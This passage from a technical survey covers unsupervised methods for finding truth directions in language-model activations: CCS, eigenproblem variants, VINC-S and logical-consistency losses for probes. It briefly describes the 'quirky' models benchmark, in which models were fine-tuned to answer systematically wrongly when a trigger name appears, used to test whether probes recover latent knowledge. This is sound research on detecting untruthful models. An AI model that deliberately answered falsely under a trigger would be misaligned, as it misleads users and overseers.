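If the probe's vector has a fixed length, its outputs can be near 0 or 1 only when the activations' projections onto it are far from zero. The confidence term should therefore favour directions along which the activations vary a lot. Schouten and Bloem checked this on IMDB by comparing the learned directions with the principal components of the activations. Probes trained on consistency alone lay almost entirely outside the first few components, and adding the confidence term moved them closer to those components. When probes were trained on the confidence term alone,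 their cosine similarity with the first component averaged more than 0.5 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle).

This helps partly because contrast pairs make truth prominent. Half of the texts are true, half are false, and little else changes within a pair, so truth is likely to be among the top components, especially at the answer word. But if some other feature varies more than truth, the same effect leads the probe to that feature instead. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and PCA on pair differences, along with several other methods, on Llama 3.1. None was reliable when the data contained a feature more prominent than truth.

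The pull towards extreme outputs also makes them a poor guide to the probe's reliability. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) trained CCS probes on the encoder and the decoder of UnifiedQA, using yes-no questions. The encoder probe gave much more confident outputs, but its accuracy was 52.3%. The decoder probe's outputs clustered around 0.5, and its accuracy was 97.8%. Fry and colleagues recommend that researchers stop treating the outputs as probabilities.

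### Consistency relative to variation

The second reason why high variance helps has to do with what consistency means for a linear probe. Without a bias, the outputs for a pair add up to one exactly when

θ·x+ = −θ·x−, that is, θ·(x+ + x−) = 0

The consistency term is lowest when the two activations project to opposite sides of zero, equally far from it, so it favors directions along which the sums x+ + x− are small. But the sums are also small along any direction in which the activations hardly vary. Every projection there is close to zero, so every output is close to 0.5 and each pair of outputs adds up to about one, whatever the texts mean. A space with thousands of dimensions has many such directions, and a probe trained on consistency alone tends to converge to one of them.

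Schouten and Bloem conclude that the sums should be small relative to how much the activations vary along the same direction, a property they call relative contrast consistency. In CCS, the confidence term encourages this indirectly by pushing the probe away from directions with little variance. It keeps pushing toward higher variance even when truth accounts for a modest amount and another feature accounts for more.

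To optimise relative consistency directly, they put the centred activations into matrices with one text per row. X₊ holds the "Yes" activations and X₋ holds the "No" activations in the same order. X± stacks the rows of both, and they define C = X₊ + X₋ and D = X₊ − X₋. For a unit vector n, nᵀCᵀCn is the sum of the squared projections of C's rows onto n, and the same holds for the other matrices.

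The first version, difference-relative contrast (DRC), subtracts the variation of the activations from that of the sums or differences:

(CᵀC − X±ᵀX±) n = λn  and  (DᵀD − X±ᵀX±) t = μt

These are eigenproblems. Each solution is an eigenvector, a direction that the matrix in brackets only scales or flips, and the eigenvalue λ or μ is the scaling factor. In the first problem, the best candidate for a truth direction is the n with the most negative λ, because the sums vary much less along it than the activations do. In the second, it is the t with the largest μ.

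Both problems have the same solutions. When the products are multiplied out, CᵀC equals X±ᵀX± + K and DᵀD equals X±ᵀX± − K, where

K = X₊ᵀX₋ + X₋ᵀX₊

Subtracting X±ᵀX± leaves K in one problem and −K in the other, so both have the same eigenvectors in reverse order. Schouten and Bloem had hoped that the sums would give the best direction for separating true from false, and that the differences would give the direction along which to move an activation to change its truth value. These two directions can differ, but the method always returns the same vector for both.

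The second version, ratio-relative contrast (RRC), divides instead of subtracting:

CᵀCn = λX±ᵀX±n  and  DᵀDt = μX±ᵀX±t

Here λ is the variation of the sums divided by the variation of the activations. It is 0 if the two members of every pair cancel, 1 if their projections are uncorrelated, and 2 if their projections are identical. For any direction, the ratio for the sums and the ratio for the differences add to 2, so these two problems also have the same solutions.

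### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activations have only two coordinates and there are four questions:

| Question | Right answer | x+ | x− | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | (1, 4) | (−2, 0) | (−1, 4) | (3, 4) |
| 2 | Yes | (2, −4) | (−1, 0) | (1, −4) | (3, −4) |
| 3 | No | (−1, 4) | (2, 0) | (1, 4) | (−3, 4) |
| 4 | No | (−2, −4) | (1, 0) | (−1, −4) | (−3, −4) |

The first coordinate tracks truth, though the members of a pair don't cancel exactly. The second represents something unrelated to truth that shows up only in the "Yes" texts. Both groups of activations already have a mean of zero. The numbers are chosen so that each method's best direction is one of the two axes, and it is enough to compare the squares added up along each axis. The last row repeats the second coordinate after dividing all its values by ten:

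| Direction | Sums | Differences | All activations | Sums minus all (DRC) | Sums divided by all (RRC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 4 | 36 | 20 | −16 | 0.2 |
| Second coordinate | 64 | 64 | 64 | 0 | 1 |
| Second coordinate, ten times smaller | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | 1 |

CRC-TPC selects for the largest differences. With the original numbers, it selects the second coordinate, since 64 is more than 36, and gets two of the four questions right. The consistency requirement alone selects for the smallest sums and correctly selects the first coordinate.

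When the second coordinate is ten times smaller, the two methods' results reverse. CRC-TPC now finds truth, while the consistency requirement selects the second coordinate because 0.64 is less than 4. DRC and RRC select the first coordinate in both cases.

DRC still favors variance to some extent. If the first coordinate were ten times larger, its DRC score would go from −16 to −1,600, although the pairs would be no more consistent. A prominent feature with moderate consistency can therefore still score better than a faint one with perfect consistency. The coordinate's RRC score would stay at 0.2. But RRC can fail when there are fewer texts than dimensions, because it may then find a direction along which the training pairs cancel by chance.

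### Where the top component is the wrong one

On the datasets where CCS was reliable, DRC and RRC matched its accuracy almost exactly, and they need no random starting point. At the answer word, so did CRC-TPC. Its accuracy was within a point of CCS's median on all five of them, which supports Emmons. One token later, at the full stop, the results were different. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with the range of CCS over 30 starting points in brackets:

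| Dataset | CCS median | CRC-TPC | DRC | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92 (92–92) | 56 | 93 | 94 |
| Translations | 99 (99–99) | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities | 98 (98–99) | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon | 93 (92–93) | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| IMDB | 88 (87–89) | 87 | 89 | 88 |
| EntailmentBank | 93 (48–94) | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI | 85 (81–93) | 81 | 87 | 87 |
| COPA | 47 (47–52) | 49 | 48 | 47 |
| RTE | 57 (45–68) | 58 | 58 | 56 |

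On comparisons, cities and Amazon reviews, CRC-TPC is close to guessing, while the other three methods exceed 90% accuracy. The pair differences contained the information needed to classify the texts, but PCA ranked something else first. The second principal component classified 97% of the texts correctly on cities and 92% on Amazon reviews, and the fourth classified 94% correctly on comparisons.

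Schouten and Bloem think that the top component was a direction of high overall variance, like the second coordinate in the example. This explanation fits the algebra. CRC-TPC maximises the variation of the activations minus K, whereas DRC drops the variation and keeps only K. This is the only difference between the two methods, so the variation term must have made CRC-TPC choose the wrong direction on these three datasets.

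Emmons's conclusion holds for the conditions Burns and colleagues tested, where activations come from the last token of a text that ends in the answer. Truth is so prominent among the pair differences there that almost any method finds it. The conclusion doesn't extend to every position in a text. At the full stop, requiring paired activations to have opposite projections raised accuracy on the cities dataset from 51% to 99%.

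The ablations don't establish how much the consistency term contributes to CCS at the full stop. Their figures for the complete loss match those for the answer word, where the term matters least, so an ablation at the full stop would be more informative. All of these results come from one layer of one model.

DRC and RRC solve eigenproblems, so their results don't depend on a random starting point as those of CCS do, but on the harder datasets they are sometimes less accurate than a typical CCS probe. On EntailmentBank, CCS reached 93% from a typical start, slightly more than DRC and RRC, although an unlucky start left it at 48%. At the answer word on SNLI, the median CCS probe scored 86%, DRC 82% and RRC 73%.

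### What the eigenvalues report

An eigenproblem yields several directions at right angles to each other, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the pairs contrast along it. If a dataset isolates a single feature, and the model represents that feature along one direction, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, as it was on Amazon reviews. On SNLI the eigenvalues declined gradually, which suggests that several things change between the two members of a pair. The decline was generally most gradual on the datasets where the accuracy of CCS depended on the starting point. On those datasets, CCS can end at any of several directions, depending on where it starts.

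Schouten and Bloem used this on COPA, where two eigenvalues stood out. Each COPA item describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects. They looked at the items with the most extreme projections onto the first eigenvector and found that it separated unpleasant outcomes from pleasant ones. For "The host served dinner to his guests", the effect that the guests went hungry had a projection of about 3.2, and the effect that they were gracious had a projection of about −2.3. The plausible answer was sometimes the pleasant one and sometimes the unpleasant one, so the direction did not show which answer was correct.

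The second eigenvector predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly more often than the best of the 30 CCS probes (68%). The model therefore encoded something about plausibility that CCS usually missed. However, the eigenvalues only show that there are two candidates. A researcher needs labels or has to read examples to tell which one is truth. The interpretation of the first eigenvector as sentiment is also based on only a few items.

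### Several features at once

The method can also be used to look for more than one feature on purpose. For each city, Schouten and Bloem took an affirmative and a negated sentence that name the correct country, and another such pair that names a wrong one. C becomes the sum of all four activations, so that features the sentences share add up while features that differ among them cancel. Alternatively, D can stack the activation differences for all six possible pairs of sentences.

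On cities held out from training, the first eigenvector separated true sentences from false ones. The second separated sentences that name the correct country from those that name a wrong one, regardless of negation. The third tracked polarity (whether the sentence was affirmative or negated). This agrees with earlier findings that truth and polarity share a small subspace.

The evidence is how cleanly each direction separated the groups. The number of directions is less informative than it may seem, because the averages of four groups can differ in at most three independent ways. The right angles between the directions are not a discovery either, because the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be chosen to be at right angles.

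### Other objectives

Before the eigenproblems, Fry and colleagues had already replaced the CCS loss with one built from sums and differences. For a unit vector θ, let σ_m² be the mean square of θ·(x+ + x−) and σ_d² the mean square of θ·(x+ − x−). Their midpoint-displacement loss is

L = (λ − 1)σ_d² + λσ_m²

where λ is now a setting between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, minimising the loss means maximising the differences, as CRC-TPC does. At λ = 1, only the sums count. Halfway between, at λ = ½, the variance of the activations cancels out and the loss has the same solution as DRC.

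The negation loss came from examining how the sigmoid affects CCS. A probe needs a large difference between the two projections of a pair to push their outputs apart. But if the midpoint of the pair is far from zero, both projections fall in the flat part of the sigmoid, and the outputs end up both near 1 or both near 0. CCS therefore has to balance making the difference between the projections large against keeping their sum close to zero.

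They tested the idea on UnifiedQA, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo with five datasets, and chose λ in two ways. When they chose it to imitate CCS, the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with those of CCS. That is high, given that CCS probes from different starting points averaged only 0.78 with one another. When they chose λ for accuracy, the new loss did better than CCS:

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) |
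|---|---|
| Random directions | 63.9 |
| CCS | 71.1 |
| Midpoint-displacement, λ chosen to match CCS | 71.8 |
| PCA on differences | 73.1 |
| Midpoint-displacement, λ chosen for accuracy | 75.6 |
| Labelled probe | 86.7 |

The 4.5-point lead over CCS isn't a fair gain for an unsupervised method, because Fry and colleagues needed labels to choose λ. The PCA result doesn't have this problem. PCA was more accurate than CCS on DeBERTa, GPT-Neo and UnifiedQA's encoder, but almost eight points less accurate on UnifiedQA's decoder. The directions PCA found had a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with those CCS found, so two probes can have similar accuracy without finding similar directions.

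Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". They trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They scored each probe by the fraction it closed of the AUROC gap between an untruthful and a truthful predictor. CCS and CRC-TPC both scored 0.54, while the best probe trained with labels scored 0.75.

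Mallen and colleagues also trained the two unsupervised methods on all the questions, including Bob's. Burns had defended using CCS this way, but its score dropped to 0.15, while the score of CRC-TPC, the simpler method, dropped to 0.36.

Researchers at EleutherAI, two of whom had also worked on the quirky models, used the same benchmark for VINC-S. The name stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision, the four things that the method rewards. It finds the unit vector w that maximises

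wᵀ(αA_conf + βA_inv + γA_cons + σA_sup)w

The matrix A_conf measures how much the "Yes" and "No" activations vary, and A_cons measures how strongly the two members of a pair vary in opposite directions. A_inv penalises differences between paraphrases of the same statement, because rewording should not change a truth value. If labels are available, A_sup rewards separation between the averages of true and false statements. The researcher sets the weights α, β, γ and σ. The solution is again an eigenvector, so there is no training loop.

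Several other methods are special cases of this formula. Setting α and γ equal and the other weights to zero gives CRC-TPC. Using only σ gives the difference between the two labelled averages. Using only γ, with a single wording for each statement, gives DRC.

The gains were small. When the researchers trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648 averaged over all layers, compared with 0.630 for the difference of averages and 0.611 for CRC-TPC. Paraphrases helped slightly, if at all. EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful and published it for transparency.

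The negation term was harmful in this average. The best settings all left it out and included variance, which the team had expected to be useless because it has no logical justification. At the full stop, by contrast, consistency corrected the probe and variance led it away from the truth. The results may differ because the VINC-S probes read activations at the answer word, where variance is a good guide to truth, and because the average includes layers at which the model may not yet have computed an answer. At the earliest layer with enough information, nearly any setting that included variance worked.

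EleutherAI points out a further limitation of the benchmark. The fine-tuning had trained the models to produce an answer at the end of a prompt, but contrast pairs require them to read a text that already contains one. The probes therefore relied on activations from a situation that the fine-tuning had not covered.

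## Losses for implication, conjunction and order

A probe that only detects the word "not" satisfies negation consistency perfectly but fails on implications, so training on implications as well might exclude such a probe. Training on a logical rule requires a penalty, a number that is zero when the probe's outputs obey the rule and grows gradually as they depart from it. Each rule can be written as several different penalties, which identify the same violations when every output is 0 or 1 but differ for outputs in between.

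### Four ways to score an implication

Let A be "Paris is in France" and B "Paris is in Europe", and let a and b be the probe's outputs for them. Since A implies B, implication consistency requires a ≤ b. The most direct penalty is

max(0, a − b)²

If a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09. It requires only that the outputs are probabilities and that A implies B.

Fuzzy logic treats the outputs as degrees of truth and computes the degree of a compound statement from the degrees of its parts. Two standard formulas for "if A then B" are

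Łukasiewicz: min(1, 1 − a + b)

Reichenbach: 1 − a + ab

In the example, the two formulas give the implication values of 0.7 and 0.64. A completely true implication has the value 1, so the losses are 0.3 and 0.36.

The two formulas differ in the weight they give to the one valuation that makes "if A then B" false, in which A is true and B is false. Reichenbach's formula gives it a(1 − b) = 0.36, which is correct if A and B are independent. Łukasiewicz's formula gives it a − b = 0.3, the smallest weight that any probability distribution allows, which is correct if A and B overlap as much as possible. The Łukasiewicz loss is therefore the first penalty without the square.

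The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all valuations (rows of the truth table) that satisfy a rule, treating the individual statements as independent. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024) applies it to implications. For example, if A has a probability of 0.9 and B has a probability of 0.6, three valuations satisfy "A implies B": both true (0.54), only B true (0.06) and both false (0.04). These add up to 0.64, so the loss is −ln 0.64, or about 0.45.

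For a single implication, the semantic loss is the negative logarithm of Reichenbach's value. The semantic loss and fuzzy logic differ when a statement occurs twice in a formula. No valuation satisfies "A and not A", so the semantic loss gives it probability zero. A fuzzy logic that multiplies the degrees of the parts gives it a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 0.5.

The table compares the four on other outputs. The two middle columns give degrees of truth, where 1 is best, and the other two give losses, where 0 is best:

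| a | b | Squared penalty | Łukasiewicz | Reichenbach | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite |

The outputs in the second row are consistent probabilities, but the semantic loss still penalises them because it assumes that A and B are independent. If A implies B, the two can be independent only when A is certainly false or B is certainly true. These are also the only cases in which the semantic loss is zero, so it rewards confidence as well as consistency, even when uncertainty is justified.

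The penalties also correct a violation differently. At a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, the squared penalty falls as fast when a falls as when b rises. The semantic loss falls more than twice as fast when b rises (a slope of 1.41) as when a falls (0.63).

### Implications that cost nothing to satisfy

A probe that gives every statement the same output satisfies a ≤ b for every implication, so the squared penalty and the Łukasiewicz loss are both zero. The semantic loss penalises a constant output of 0.5, but not of 0 or 1. The CCS loss penalises every constant output.

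An implication is also satisfied whenever its antecedent (the "if" part) is false, so all four losses are zero when a is 0, whatever b is. Training can therefore reduce the loss on a set of implications by lowering the outputs for every statement that appears as an antecedent, including the true ones. Calanzone and colleagues prevent this for antecedents they know to be true by adding the antecedent to the rule. "A, and if A then B" is satisfied only when A and B are both true, so the loss becomes −ln(ab), which is 0.62 in the example. This method requires a label for each such antecedent.

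In these examples, the researcher knows that A implies B. If the researcher also applies the probe to the sentence "if A then B" and it outputs c, the laws of probability require b ≥ a + c − 1. With a = 0.9 and c = 0.8, b must be at least 0.7. This bound assumes the truth-table meaning of "if", under which "If Paris is in Spain, it is on the moon" counts as true because Paris is not in Spain. People don't usually understand conditionals that way, and a language model may not represent them that way either.

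An alternative is the Cooper–Cantwell truth table, in which a conditional with a false antecedent is neither true nor false. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this table to language models. It takes a model's probabilities of true, false and neither for each of the antecedent, the consequent and the conditional, and derives four inequalities that hold exactly when a single joint distribution could produce all these probabilities. It then measures how far the model's probabilities are from the nearest set that satisfies the inequalities. The paper uses this distance as a test, not as a training loss, and only for one conditional at a time.

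Implications can distinguish the true side of a probe from the false side, which negations cannot. Replacing every output p with 1 − p preserves negation consistency but turns a ≤ b into a ≥ b. Suppose a probe gives 0.1 to "Berlin is in France" and 0.9 to "Berlin is in Europe". After the flip, the outputs are 0.9 and 0.1, and the squared penalty rises from 0 to 0.64.

This works only if the implication is strict, meaning that A implies B but B doesn't imply A, and only if some pairs have a false antecedent and a true consequent. Those pairs satisfy the implication trivially, but they fix the sign. When the outputs for the two sentences about Paris are 0.9 and 0.95, flipping them adds a penalty of only 0.0025. The researcher doesn't have to know which pairs fix the sign, because comparing the total penalty before and after the flip is enough.

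### Conjunctions and the set of coherent outputs

Besides being at most as probable as either of its parts, a conjunction can't be too improbable if both parts are likely. With outputs a and b for the parts, the output c for "A and B" must satisfy

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ c ≤ min(a, b)

The product rule, c = ab, is correct only for independent statements. Let A be "the coin landed heads", with a = 0.5. The rule gives 0.25 both to "A and not A", which can't be true, and to "A and A", which has a probability of 0.5. The correct values, 0 and 0.5, are the two ends of the range that the bounds allow. A probe trained on the product rule would learn to give contradictions a positive probability. The bounds never require this, but they don't determine c within the range.

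*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes the bounds geometrically. In its example, the outputs a, b and c for the statements "it is warm", "it is rainy" and "it is warm and rainy" form a point in a cube. The four valuations are the points (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Every coherent set of probabilities is a weighted average of these points, so the coherent sets fill a tetrahedron. Its four faces correspond to c ≥ 0, c ≤ a, c ≤ b and c ≥ a + b − 1.

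A researcher could square the violation of each bound and add the squares. If the outputs are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the third is 0.1 below its lower bound of 0.3, so the penalty is 0.01. Hess and Levine propose a more general measure, the distance from the outputs to the nearest coherent point. Here that point is about (0.67, 0.57, 0.23), which changes each output by the same amount.

If the distance is twice the sum of squared differences, this measure equals the consistency term of CCS for a statement and its negation, and max(0, a − b)² for an implication. Both penalties are therefore special cases of one method, which applies to any set of logically related statements.

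They also cite a theorem by Predd and colleagues that gives a reason to prefer coherent outputs. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score for reporting their real probabilities. Under any such rule, moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent point, as measured by a distance that matches the rule, improves the score whatever turns out to be true. For the outputs 0.9 and 0.6 in the implication example, the nearest point is (0.75, 0.75). The sum of squared errors falls from 0.17 to 0.125 if both statements are true, and from 0.97 to 0.625 if only B is true. If both are false, it falls only from 1.17 to 1.125, so coherent outputs can still be very inaccurate.

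Hess and Levine suggest training probes at several layers, on several paraphrases of each statement and on related statements, using the distance to coherence as the loss. They suspect that a model's beliefs come from many internal heuristics that sometimes conflict. If the distance stays large after training, the model may have no belief on the matter, or the probes may have missed the right heuristics.

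Training a probe this way still requires something that favours confident outputs. One proposed option penalises the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the least certain distribution that fits the corrected outputs. Another relies on the incoherence measure itself. If random noise with variance S² shifts the two projections of a contrast pair, it changes the outputs most when they are near 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest. With a distance based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected incoherence is about S²p(1 − p)/2, which is lowest when the output p is close to 0 or 1.

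This second option looks doubtful. The same calculation for the squared consistency term gives 2S²p²(1 − p)², which falls even faster as p approaches 0 or 1, yet the probes that Schouten and Bloem trained on that term alone did badly.

### One right answer among several

If exactly one of M candidate answers is correct, their probabilities must add up to one. The penalty is (p₁ + … + p_M − 1)². Checking the candidates two at a time is not enough, because three mutually exclusive answers could each get 0.5. No pair would add up to more than one, but all three would add up to 1.5.

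For two classes, exclusion is a form of negation consistency. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024), which also builds on CCS, uses exclusion as a constraint for training probes on binary classification. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a probe on exclusion among more than two answers. Its method, LoVer, chooses among a language model's solutions to the same problem without using labels or changing the model.

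They take the ten or so most likely first tokens of a solution and let the model continue from each. After each solution they add either "This is a true answer." or "This is a false answer." The probe, a network with two hidden layers, reads the activation at the last token from a middle layer. Its loss has three parts:

- The CCS loss applies to the "true" and "false" versions of each solution.
- Solutions that end in the same answer should get the same output, with the squared difference as the penalty. This is an implication in both directions, since max(0, a − b)² + max(0, b − a)² = (a − b)².
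- The "true" outputs for one solution from each group of answers should add up to one.

With the last part of the loss alone, the outputs tended to become uniform, because four outputs of 0.25 satisfy the sum without identifying an answer. Wang and colleagues therefore rescaled the outputs to add up to one and added their entropy to the loss. The entropy is 1.39 for four equal outputs, 0.94 for (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and 0 for (1, 0, 0, 0).

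To choose an answer, they either add up the outputs of all solutions that reach it ("sum") or take the highest one ("max"). The table shows accuracy in per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Model | Majority vote | LoVer, sum | LoVer, max | Same probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 50.4 | 61.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 80.0 | 70.6 | 83.2 |
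| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5 | 91.4 | 83.5 | 92.1 |

Summing the probe's outputs for each answer is more accurate than a majority vote on all three models, but the sum also grows with the number of solutions that reach the answer. The maximum depends on the probe alone, and it is less accurate than the vote on Llama and Qwen. The probe's outputs are therefore useful as weights in a vote, but they don't reliably identify the right solution by themselves.

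The maximum also better shows what each part of the loss contributes. On Mistral, it fell from 50.4% to 38.1% without the exclusion term, to 34.8% without the negation loss and to 44.2% without the term for equal answers. The equal-answers term can be wrong even in principle, because a solution may reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. The choice of layer mattered just as much. Layer 20 gave the 50.4%, and none of the other four reported layers exceeded 39%.

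Without the exclusion term, the probe tended to give 1 to every text ending in "true answer" and 0 to every text ending in "false answer". CCS avoids the same shortcut by centring the activations. Exclusion prevents it because M outputs of 1 add up to M rather than 1. Exclusion also fixes the sign when there are more than two answers. If one of four answers gets 1 and the others get 0, flipping the outputs gives a sum of 3 and a penalty of (3 − 1)² = 4.

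The rule assumes that one of the candidates is correct. Wang and colleagues found that this held for 91% of GSM8K problems with a Qwen2.5 model. The assumption may often be false on harder problems, and when it is, the loss trains the probe to favour one wrong answer over the others.

### From pairs to ordered lists

The comparisons in an ordering are also linked. If Russia is larger than Canada and Canada is larger than Brazil, then Russia must be larger than Brazil. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) extended CCS to orderings. Its method, Contrast-Consistent Ranking (CCR), trains a linear probe to rank the items in a list without labels.

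The version closest to CCS turns every pair of items into a question, such as "Is Canada larger than Brazil?", adds "Yes" and "No" in turn, and uses the original CCS loss. Eight items give 28 pairs, or 56 if each pair appears in both orders, so one list can supply a whole training set. But the model has to read every pair, and the comparisons can be circular.

The other versions use one prompt for each item, such as "The size of Canada is [MASK]", and take the activation at the masked token. The probe gives each item a score s between 0 and 1. For a pair of items, an ordinary margin loss requires the higher-ranked item to score at least m more than the other. Since nobody has told the probe which item that is, CCR calculates the loss for both orders and keeps the smaller one:

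min{max(0, s_A − s_B + m), max(0, s_B − s_A + m)}

This equals max(0, m − |s_A − s_B|). With the margin m = 0.2 that Stoehr and colleagues used, scores of 0.7 and 0.6 give a loss of 0.1, and scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give a loss of 0.

The triplet version requires one of three items to be closer to one of the remaining two than to the other, by at least the margin. Again, either of the two can be the closer one. The third version, an ordinal regression, gives every item K scores, one for each rank. With four items, the item at rank 3 should have the scores (1, 1, 1, 0). If each rank occurs once, the items' first scores add up to 4, the second to 3, the third to 2 and the fourth to 1. The consistency term encourages these sums, and a confidence term pushes each score towards 0 or 1.

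None of these three losses depends on which item gets which score, so exchanging the scores of Russia and Monaco would leave the total loss unchanged. They also don't need to enforce transitivity, because ranking items by a single score can't produce a cycle. CCR finds the right order only because the probe is linear and has to spread the items along one direction in the activations. The method works if the feature that most easily separates the items is the one named in the prompt.

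Stoehr and colleagues tested CCR on DeBERTa (100 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million), and compared it with prompting these models and the larger MPT-7B. Three datasets require knowledge of facts. They contain 69 lists from Wikipedia (such as countries by size), 38 lists of adjectives by intensity and two synthetic lists. In the other three, the prompt supplies the information. They contain 805 lists of product reviews to rank by how positive they are, 362 lists of people and organisations to rank by their importance in a news text, and two more synthetic lists.

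CCR ranked items better than prompting did on DeBERTa and GPT-2, but the difference was small on MPT-7B. The triplet loss was the best version of CCR on average. The main experiment trained and tested each probe on the same list. The probes also worked on lists held out from training, especially when the lists resembled each other, and did only a little worse than probes trained with labels.

The evaluation counts a completely reversed list as correct, which makes scores on short lists hard to interpret. If the better direction is chosen for each list, a random order of four items gets 69% of the pairs right on average. Prompting is scored the same way, so this doesn't explain the advantage of CCR. But Stoehr and colleagues point out that prompts for single items or whole lists may have scored lower because they didn't specify whether the highest or the lowest item should come first.

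### Which losses have trained a probe

The penalties differ in how far researchers have taken them:

| Rule | Penalty | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Two outputs add up to one | Probes, in CCS and its successors |
| Same truth value | Squared difference | Probes, by Wang and colleagues for equal answers and by EleutherAI for paraphrases |
| Exactly one answer | Outputs add up to one, plus entropy | Probes, by Wang and colleagues |
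| Order | Margin, triplet or ordinal loss | Probes, by Stoehr and colleagues |
| One-way implication | max(0, a − b)² | Derived from probability theory |
| Conjunction | Bounds, or distance to coherent outputs | Derived, and proposed for probes by Hess and Levine |
| Any formula without quantifiers | Semantic loss | Language models, by Calanzone and colleagues |

Published probes trained on one-way implications or on the bounds for conjunctions are hard to find. The main exception is the Logic Tensor Probe, whose outputs serve as predicates in a differentiable first-order logic. Researchers more often use compound statements to test a probe after training it, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* does with conjunctions and disjunctions.

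All of these losses assume that the model represents something that obeys the rule, which may not be true. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether the probability judgements of seven frontier models follow the law of total probability, by which the probability of an event is the sum of its probabilities over all the cases. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the models. Their activations may be more or less coherent than these expressed judgements. But if a model's representation of truth is inconsistent, a consistency loss can lead the probe to a different feature that fits the rule better.

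### Training the language model instead

Calanzone and colleagues fine-tuned Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, to make its answers consistent with the rules. They applied the semantic loss to the probabilities the model gave to its answers. The training data contained 1,072 facts about seven entities and 2,224 general implications, such as "if something is a flower, it is mortal". The test data contained 12,636 facts about 85 entities, which the model had not seen in training.

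They measured consistency as the share of implications that the model respected among those whose antecedent it accepted. The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how well the model identified the true facts. ConCoRD, one of the comparisons, leaves the model unchanged and uses an external reasoner to correct its answers:

| Method | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.81 | 0.83 |
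| Original model with ConCoRD | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on antecedents | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Semantic loss, antecedents and implications | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Ordinary fine-tuning failed because about 90% of the facts were false, and the model learned to label almost everything false. The model still had a consistency of 0.72, even though the measure leaves out implications whose antecedents the model labels false. The advantage of the semantic loss also depended on the amount of training data. With 75% of all the facts used for training, ordinary fine-tuning was equally consistent (0.98) and had a slightly higher F1 score (0.97 against 0.95).

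Unlike training a probe, fine-tuning changes the model's weights and therefore its activations. If a probe on the fine-tuned model satisfied an implication, the fine-tuning might have created the structure that the probe detects, so the result would not show that the original model had it. The result would still be informative about the fine-tuned model, because the semantic loss applies to next-word probabilities, and consistent answers do not guarantee a consistent direction in the activations. Training the same kind of probe before and after fine-tuning would show how much the activations had changed.

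## Probes trained on a knowledge base in first-order logic

CCS and its successors treat every statement as a unit. To make a probe accept "Gordon is a carnivore" whenever it accepts "Gordon is a German Shepherd", a researcher has to write down that pair of sentences, and then another pair for the next animal. First-order logic divides statements into parts. It has names for objects, predicates for their properties and relations, variables, and quantifiers such as ∀ ("for all"). The single formula

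∀x (GermanShepherd(x) → Carnivore(x))

covers every German Shepherd. Manigrasso, Schouten and colleagues (2024), in *Probing LLMs for logical reasoning*, built a probe whose outputs serve as the predicates of such a logic. They call it a Logic Tensor Probe, and they wanted to use it to find out whether, and at which layer, a language model draws logical conclusions.

### A logic with degrees of truth

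*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) describes the framework behind the probe. A name in this logic stands for a vector of numbers. A predicate is a function, usually a small neural network, that takes such vectors and returns a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Badreddine and colleagues call this link between symbols and numbers "grounding". Connectives combine degrees of truth. If A has degree a and B has degree b, then "not A" gets 1 − a, "A and B" gets ab, "A or B" gets a + b − ab, and "if A then B" gets Reichenbach's value, 1 − a + ab. These operations have derivatives, so gradient descent can adjust the networks to make a given set of formulas as true as possible.

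The quantifier "for all" turns many degrees into one. A plain mean would be too lenient, because a few clear exceptions would hardly lower it, and the minimum would depend on a single example. The framework uses a compromise:

∀: 1 − [(1/n) Σ (1 − aᵢ)^p]^(1/p)

With p = 1 this formula gives the mean, and as p grows the result approaches the minimum. Manigrasso and colleagues set p to 2, so three examples with degrees of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.59, compared with a mean of 0.7.

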